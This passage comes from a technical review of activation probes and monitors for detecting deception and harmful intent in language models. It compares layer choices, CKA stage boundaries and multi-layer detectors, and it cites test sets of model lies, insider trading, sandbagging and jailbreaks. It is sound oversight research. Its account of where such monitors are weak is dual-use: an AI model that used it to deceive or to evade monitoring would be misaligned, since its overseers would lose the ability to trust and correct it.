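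### Why the best layer looks better than it is

Picking the highest score in a sweep exaggerates how good the probe is. Suppose the probes on all 32 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, about what 250 honest and 250 deceptive examples would give. The highest of the 32 scores will then average about 0.84. In a real model, probes on neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9 between layers, the highest score would average about 0.81, but the layer it came from would still be arbitrary.

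Natarajan and colleagues tested a similar choice, among 16 instruction pairs instead of layers. They split each test set in half, found the best probe on one half and checked its rank on the other. It ranked first again in 45% of trials, compared with 6% by chance, and in the top three in 67%. The choice was therefore informative, but another probe usually did better on the second half. It was least reliable on some of the datasets where all the probes did badly, where a better choice would help most.

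The basic control is to choose the layer on one set of examples and report its score on another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* does this by choosing layers only on training data. It also keeps the honest and deceptive versions of each fact in the same cross-validation fold, so that a probe isn't trained on one version and tested on the other.

Testing probes on new examples of the same kind of deception doesn't protect against distribution shift, so researchers should also hold out entire kinds of deception. Comparing layers on two or three held-out kinds would show whether the best layer stays the same. Repeating the comparison on resampled examples would show which layers are effectively tied, and a developer could then report all the tied layers instead of just one.

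Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks, in which researchers give each word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does nearly as well on these labels as on the real ones, its success on the real ones may come from memorising words. For deception, researchers could give arbitrary labels to scenarios or answer templates. A layer where the probe scores clearly higher on the real labels is a better candidate for a monitor than one where it scores high on both.

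### Deception and harm compared by depth

The depths in the table come from sweeps that used different kinds of test, and a plateau on familiar examples is weaker evidence than a peak on new ones.

| Model | Property | Best layer or plateau, by relative depth | Test data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Deception under instruction | Plateau, 34–63% | Same kind as training | *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* |
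| Llama-3.3-70B | Deception | 28% chosen; sharp drop after 36% on one test | Role-playing for the choice; insider trading for the drop | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | Deception under instruction | Plateau, 34–97% | Same kind as training | *Two Kinds of Deception, Two Kinds of Signal* |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | Concealed insider trading | Plateau, 0–59%; last quarter untested | Same scenario as training | *Two Kinds of Deception, Two Kinds of Signal* |
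| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Lies about facts | Plateau, all layers | New subject, same template | *Rift* |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | Four kinds of lie | 20% or 66%, depending on the lie; no others tested | New kinds of lie | Moustafa and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful requests | 38% on validation data, 31% on test data; nearly flat | WildGuardMix | Oldfield and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful requests | 43% | WildGuardMix | Oldfield and colleagues |
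| Phi-3-mini | Disguised harmful requests | Plateau, 0–31% | Disguised prompts, after training on open ones | Rahman |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful requests | AUROC of 0.946 at 50% | New prompts | Li and Harris |

Llama-3.1-8B is the only model with a layer sweep for both deception and harmful intent. Deception probe performance plateaus from layer 11 to layer 20. The harm probe did best at layer 12 on validation data, and its F1 was only 0.6 points lower at layer 20. Both properties are therefore readable over much the same range, and probing for both at a single layer in that range would lose little performance on either. Neither sweep is precise enough to show whether the two probes peak at the same layer.

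A stage map could explain this overlap with one long middle stage. But a model without stages could also produce it, if early layers wrote both signals into the residual stream and later updates gradually made them harder to read. The scores would be evidence for the map only if they changed abruptly at one of its boundaries.

Haim and McNamee's switch from processing context to forming the prediction would fall near layer 21 of this model, which allows a rough test of whether probe performance changes there. The harm probe's F1 fell by 0.39 points between layers 16 and 20, by 0.51 between layers 20 and 24, and by 0.33 between layers 24 and 30. This looks like a slow decline with no clear step at the switch. The deception plateau ends at layer 20 only because the researchers set the cutoff at 0.996. A slightly lower cutoff could have moved the end of the plateau past the switch.

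## Placing a probe by stage boundaries compared with other ways

No published study appears to have tested boundary-guided placement directly for deception or harmful intent, by training one probe at a layer chosen from a CKA map and another at a layer chosen by a simpler rule, then comparing them on the same texts. The nearest evidence comes from two papers that divide a model's layers by how clearly each separates one concept, and from an experiment that uses CKA to choose layers for faster text generation. In both cases, layers chosen without regard to boundaries did about as well or better.

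### Zones around a single concept

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, works with pairs of texts, one of which expresses a concept such as certainty or negation while the other doesn't. For each layer, Henry records the activations at the last token and computes a separation score:

S(ℓ) = ‖m₊ − m₋‖ / √((v₊ + v₋) / 2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average activations of the two groups, and v₊ and v₋ are the variances within each group, summed over every entry of the activation vector. If the averages are 3 apart and each group has a total variance of 4, the score is 1.5.

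The score often peaks at several depths. A concept allocation zone is the run of layers around one peak, bounded by the lowest points on either side. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, the score for texts about the order of events peaked at layers 4 and 12, giving two zones. A peak counts if it stands out by at least 0.5% of the curve's maximum, and two zones merge if the dip between them is shallower than 3%. Like the penalty in changepoint detection, these thresholds control how many zones are found. Henry used the default values and did not check them against known boundaries or report how other values would change the zones.

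The method always returns at least one zone, and the zones together cover every layer. For the concept of causation in GPT-2 XL, a single zone spanned all 48 layers. Each model averaged 2.2 zones per concept.

Unlike a CKA map, this method needs labelled texts, and its boundaries apply to one concept. They should therefore be a better guide to placing a probe for that concept, which makes them a favourable test of the idea that stage boundaries show where to place probes. CKA might be high within a zone and lower at its edges, but Henry leaves testing this to future work.

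The score can also fall while the concept stays just as easy to detect. Suppose the two groups' means differ by 1 along one direction, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.1 along it. A probe would separate them perfectly. But if the activations also have a total variance of 100 in other directions, S is only 0.1. S would fall further if the next layer added more unrelated variance, even though a probe there would still separate the groups perfectly.

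Henry published seven predictions before running the analysis, and the August 2026 revision of the paper confirms none of them. One was that concepts form in a similar order in different models. The original May version reported a median rank correlation of 0.473 between each model's order and the average order. Recomputing it gave 0.05. Using each concept's tallest peak instead of its highest-scoring zone gives 0.43, so the result depends heavily on which zone represents the concept.

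### Turning directions and the handoff layer

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, asks which layer in or after a zone gives the best probe. The probe is the direction from one group's average to the other's, scaled to length 1. Across 29 models and 17 concepts (493 combinations), the directions at the start and end of a zone had an average cosine of 0.285, where 1 would mean no change and 0 would mean a right angle.

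Sampling noise doesn't seem to explain such a low figure. When Henry estimated the direction at a peak layer from two separate halves of the texts, the two estimates had a cosine of about 0.97 in seven of the eight models tested. Estimates at the start of a zone are probably noisier, but hardly by enough to account for the difference.

The direction between the two groups' averages can turn without any layer rotating the residual stream. Suppose the groups differ by 1 along some direction when a zone begins, and later layers add a difference of 3.4 at a right angle to it. The direction between the averages then has a cosine of about 0.28 with the original one, even though the original difference is still there. Developers train and use a probe at the same layer, so changes in direction at later layers don't affect it.

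Henry argues that the rotation matters because a direction taken at the peak is still turning, so one taken after the zone should be more reliable. The handoff layer is the first layer after a zone, or the model's last layer if the zone runs to the end, as 45% of zones do. For the other zones, the direction at the zone's last layer had an average cosine of 0.828 with the direction one layer later, and about half exceeded 0.85, so many of these directions had not clearly settled.

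### What the depth-matched control changed

To compare layers, Henry removed the concept's direction u from the activations h at the chosen layers:

h′ = h − (h · u) u

A set of layers won if its removal left less separation between the two groups at the end of the model. Handoff layers beat peak layers in 341 of 493 combinations. But a handoff layer is usually deeper than the peak, so the model has fewer layers left to rebuild what the edit removes. The table shows how the result changed with the comparison.

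| Handoff layers compared with | Handoff layers won | Other differences between the two sets |
|---|---|---|
| The peak layer of each zone | 341 of 493 (69.2%) | Handoff layers are usually deeper |
| A single layer near the depth of the shallowest handoff layer | 361 of 382 (94.5%) | Handoff layers are deeper and more numerous |
| One layer per zone at nearly the same depth | 263 of 493 (53.3%) | Almost none |
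| Randomly placed layers, in 13 models | 169 of 221 (76.5%) | Depth |

The May version, which used the single-layer control, reported that removing the direction at handoff layers suppressed 32.5 percentage points more separation than removing it at the control layer, and presented this as confirmation that settling matters. But the experiment removed the direction at an average of 2.57 handoff layers and only one control layer. With one control layer for each zone, the advantage disappeared (p = 0.456). Leaving out four models with known measurement problems raises the win rate to 61.2% (p = 0.037), but this was the only one of eight reasonable analyses with p below 0.05. Henry withdrew the claim and attributes the advantage over peak layers mainly to depth.

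That is the simplest explanation, but the control can't fully separate the effect of being deeper from the effect of being past a boundary, because the two go together within any one model. The control uses the available layer closest in depth to the handoff layer. This is normally the layer after the handoff layer, or the layer before it when the zone runs to the end of the model. Many control layers therefore also lie past the end of a zone, where the direction should have settled too. The result does show clearly that the exact handoff layer isn't special.

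Another check suggests that the exact layer matters little. When Henry located the handoff layer separately on two halves of the texts, the results matched in only 55.2% of cases. But choosing the layer on one half and testing it on the other gave almost the same win rate over the peak in the eight models tested, 83.6% instead of 84.3%.

The revisions also withdrew claims that the direction stays stable through the remaining layers and that a model's attention type determines whether the handoff layer helps. *The Concept Allocation Zone* made the withdrawal most relevant to boundaries. Its May version described the dip between two zones as an abrupt switch between ways of encoding a concept, but a later check found that the direction doesn't reliably turn at those dips.

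All the win rates above measure how much separation disappears after an edit, but a monitor only reads activations. A smaller experiment in *Geometric Evolution Maps* is closer to actual use. In six models, Henry tested probes on held-out texts at the handoff layer and the peak layer. Average AUROC differed by about 0.006 between the two layers, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. Many probes were nearly perfect at both layers, so harder texts might still reveal a difference.

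Deception was one of the 17 concepts, but the texts were passages that language models wrote to express it, not cases in which the tested model lied. Human raters judged only about 63% of the deception pairs valid, partly because the contrasting passages expressed the opposite of deception instead of leaving it out. In the median model, the handoff layer for deception was at 96% of the depth, while most of the sweeps for a model's own deception chose much earlier layers. Following the handoff rule would often put the probe close to the output, with little evidence that it would work better there.

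### CKA-guided layers in speculative decoding

Only Goel and colleagues directly compare layers chosen with and without CKA boundaries, but their task is speculative decoding, where success means the large model accepts more of the small model's draft tokens at each step.

One version of the method picks the layers with the highest combined entropy. The other first narrows the candidates to those where CKA changes most sharply. The table gives the average number of accepted tokens over four test settings, with layers numbered from 0.

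| How the layers were chosen | Qwen3-4B: layers | Accepted tokens | Llama-3.1-8B: layers | Accepted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: near the start, middle and end | 2, 18, 33 | 4.25 | 2, 16, 29 | 4.38 |
| Entropy | 5, 23, 35 | 4.34 | 1, 22, 31 | 4.34 |
| Entropy with the CKA filter | 6, 28, 35 | 4.29 | 1, 25, 31 | 4.28 |
| Entropy, one layer only | 28 | 4.28 | 26 | 4.33 |
| Lowest entropy | 0, 1, 35 | 4.10 | Not reported | Not reported |

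With three layers, the CKA filter lowered the average in all eight settings across the two models. Compared with the fixed rule, the filtered choice was 1% better in Qwen3-4B and 2.3% worse in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, a single layer chosen by entropy did better than three layers chosen using the CKA filter.

The differences are small, partly because this task doesn't depend much on the choice of layers. Even the deliberately poor set in the last row was only 3.5% below the fixed rule. Goel and colleagues suggest that the choice matters less in Llama because its layers are so similar. If so, a CKA map may show when a developer needn't worry about the exact layers. But a draft model needs information that helps predict the next few tokens, and a faint deception signal may not help with that.

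### Fixed depths and held-out sweeps

Choosing a layer by fixed relative depth requires no stage map or labels, but a depth that works in one model may be too early or too late in another. The relative depth chosen for deception in Llama-3.1-8B would be too late in Llama-3.3-70B. The relative depth of the Apollo Research probe in Llama-3.3-70B corresponds to layer 9 in Llama-3.1-8B, two layers before the plateau in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Both mistakes are easy to avoid with a small number of labelled examples.

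A layer sweep uses the examples directly and takes little more compute than training one probe. A single pass through the model produces the activations at every layer. For 10,000 texts and Llama-3.1-8B, storing one vector per text and layer at two bytes per number takes about 2.6 gigabytes. The developer can then train 32 linear probes without running the model again. Computing a CKA map requires the same kind of pass, so it doesn't avoid the step that takes the most compute.

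The main difficulty with a sweep is finding labelled examples that resemble the monitor's inputs in deployment. Results from Natarajan and colleagues suggest how much better matching could help. Using one instruction pair for all their deception tests raised AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best pair for each type of deception, with hindsight, would have raised it by 0.108. Since the exact layer explained little of the variation in their probes, a developer with limited time would probably gain more by collecting examples of the relevant kind of deception than by refining a map of stages.

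### Monitors that read every layer

Developers can also avoid choosing a layer by reading all of them. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, do this with SIREN, a detector of harmful prompts and answers. They build it as follows:

1. Average the activations over all tokens and train a linear probe at each layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero.
2. Keep the vector entries with the largest weights, until they make up a set share of the total, usually 60% to 90%.
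3. Weight each layer by its probe's score on validation data, from 0 for the worst layer to 1 for the best.
4. Join the weighted entries from all layers and train a small neural network on them.

In Qwen3-4B, the best single-layer probes had an average F1 of about 79 across seven test sets, compared with 86.7 for SIREN. This gain of about 8 points is large by the standards of layer selection, but it could come from reading more layers, from replacing the linear probe with a neural network, or both. Training the same network on the best single layer would show how much the other layers contribute.

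The exact weighting of layers mattered much less. In two smaller models, giving every layer equal weight lowered F1 by only 1.3 points. This suggests that a detector reading all the layers can do well even without much information about which ones are best, so using stage boundaries would improve it little.

SIREN is still small compared with a separate guard model, which is a language model trained to classify harmful text. For Qwen3-4B, SIREN has 14 million trainable parameters, compared with a few thousand for a linear probe on one layer, and takes 6 hours to train on one A100 GPU. It scored 0.4 to 2.6 points below the Qwen guard models on two of the seven test sets, ToxicChat and WildGuard.

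Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on the training portions of the same seven datasets, so those scores provide little evidence of how well it handles distribution shift. SIREN beat guard models of similar size on a new dataset of reasoning traces. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether reading many layers makes a probe more robust than reading one.

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, use far fewer numbers. Their detector, HERALD, fits one harm direction at each layer and measures how closely the activation at the prompt's last token aligns with it. These measurements form a curve across the layers. A neural network with 288 parameters then takes seven features of the curve as input, including its final value, its average, its overall rise, how steadily it rises and the layer at which it first passes a threshold.

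In Llama-3.1-8B, the curves for harmful prompts stayed near zero until about layer 8 and then rose steadily to the end, while those for harmless prompts stayed flat or wavered. The curves rose even for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. This is evidence that a harm signal doesn't necessarily disappear in late layers, although Rahman suggested that it does for disguised requests in another model. HERALD fits a new direction at every layer, so it can follow information that a probe with a badly placed threshold would miss.

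The directions take up only 262 kilobytes for a model of this size, and the extra computation is negligible. Average F1 over eight test sets was between 84.7 and 89.3, depending on the model. This was 2.8 to 4.6 points above the better of two simple methods that also read activations. Those methods are weak baselines, and neither is an ordinary probe at a well-chosen middle layer. One reads only the embedding layer, before the model has done any real processing, and the other uses differences between fixed layers.

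HERALD's advantage over such a probe may be small. With Llama-3.1-8B, HERALD had an F1 score of 86.3 on WildGuardMix, while Oldfield and colleagues' linear probe at layer 10 had 85.2. The two teams may have used different versions of the model and calculated F1 differently, so the gap of about one point is only a rough estimate.

HERALD's results against guard models are also more mixed than Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest. Their table shows that on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, HERALD beat all four guards only when it used activations from OLMo2-7B, scoring 98.4 against 96.9 for the best guard. With activations from the other three models it scored from 92.1 to 95.8, yet they write that it beat every guard whichever model supplied the activations. On ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, HERALD trailed the best guard by 4 to 16 points, not the 2 to 4 they report.

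The harm curve typically passed its threshold at about layer 7 for jailbreaks and about layer 19 for social stereotypes. A CKA map has the same stage boundaries for every kind of harm, but if different kinds become readable at such different depths, no single boundary can be the right starting point for all of them.

### When a boundary could be worth using

The best argument for CKA boundaries is that finding them needs no labels. The same boundaries could be used to place many probes, including probes for behaviour that developers have rarely observed. They could also narrow the search from 32 layers to two or three.

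This would help most when labels are scarce. Suppose a developer has 25 honest and 25 deceptive examples for choosing a layer, and every layer's probe has a true AUROC of 0.80. The measured scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the errors were independent, the best of 32 layers would score about 0.13 above its true AUROC, and the best of three about 0.05 above. Real layers share many errors, so the difference would be smaller.

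But any three layers chosen in advance would bring the same benefit, such as those at 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's depth. Stage boundaries are worth computing only if they lead to better layers than even spacing does, and no experiment has shown that they do for a safety probe.

The same problem affects the argument that stages supply diverse layers for an ensemble, a monitor that combines several probes. Probes on opposite sides of a boundary may well make different mistakes, but so may probes on layers that are far apart, such as the six evenly spaced ones that Hollinsworth and colleagues use. In Llama-3.1-8B, Goel and colleagues' evenly spread layers did better than the ones that passed their CKA filter.

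A more basic objection is that a boundary marks a large change in the activations, while a deception signal can appear or disappear with hardly any effect on CKA. The layers where CKA differed most between two models were also a poor guide to which layers to transplant. Resampling can move a boundary across much of a model, so the stage map may not narrow the search for a probe layer at all.

Even a reliable boundary wouldn't determine where to place the probe. Henry's rule uses the first layer after a zone, but there could be an equally good case for the middle of a stage, where small errors in the boundary wouldn't matter. Choosing between these rules would require labelled tests, which removes part of the advantage of a method that doesn't use labels.

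The remaining use for a stage map is to suggest candidate layers. If a sharp boundary still appears after the checks for outliers and smooth change, a developer can add the layers on either side of it to a short sweep with almost no extra work, and still choose among the layers by their results on labelled data.

### A fair comparison

Depth is the hardest factor to control because each boundary in a model sits at a particular depth. Researchers could separate the two by comparing models whose boundaries are at different depths. Suppose model A has a boundary at 40% of its depth and model B has one at 60%. Researchers would train probes at both depths in both models. If 40% is simply a better depth, probes at a model's own boundary should do as well on average as probes at the other model's boundary, because switching boundaries would help B as much as it hurts A. If a model's own boundary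 matters, the probes placed there should do better on average.

The models should come from different families and have boundaries at clearly different depths, or swapping will change little. A full experiment could then proceed as follows:

1. **Find the boundaries without labels.** Compute CKA on ordinary text that plays no part in training or testing the probes. Leave out the first token, and set the penalty using smooth simulated series. If a model has no boundary, record that and use a default layer.
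2. **Fix the placement rule.** Decide before training any probe whether it goes just after the boundary or in the middle of a stage.
3. **Choose the rivals.** Compare the boundary layers with swapped boundaries, neighbouring layers, evenly spaced layers, one fixed middle depth and the winner of a held-out sweep. Include a monitor that reads every layer.
4. **Keep everything else equal.** Use the same type of probe, the same training texts and the same number of layers in each comparison. Test the all-layer monitor with both a linear probe and a neural network, and do the same for the best single layer.
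5. **Vary the number of labels.** Repeat the comparison with 50, 500 and 5,000 labelled examples, since boundaries should help most when there are few.
6. **Test on shifted data.** Train on instructed lies, choose the sweep's layer on role-playing lies, and test on insider trading and sandbagging. For harmful intent, train on open requests and test on disguised ones.

The test sets should also contain harmless texts from the same scenarios, so that a probe can't succeed by recognising the topic. Besides AUROC, researchers should report how many harmful cases each monitor catches at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With 10,000 harmless texts, that rate allows only ten false alarms, so a smaller set would give a very rough estimate.

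Each model should count as one result in the main analysis, however many concepts or datasets the researchers test on it. Henry's 493 combinations came from only 29 models, and results from the same model tend to be correlated. If the benefit of boundary placement varied between models with a standard deviation of 0.02 AUROC, detecting an average benefit of 0.01 with 80% power would take about 31 models. Detecting an average benefit of 0.02 would take about eight to ten.

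If probes at a model's own stage boundaries outperform probes at the swapped boundaries, the model's own stages are useful for deciding where to put a probe. Computing the stage map is worthwhile only if probes at the model's own boundaries also outperform probes at evenly spaced layers, or match the held-out sweep with fewer labels.
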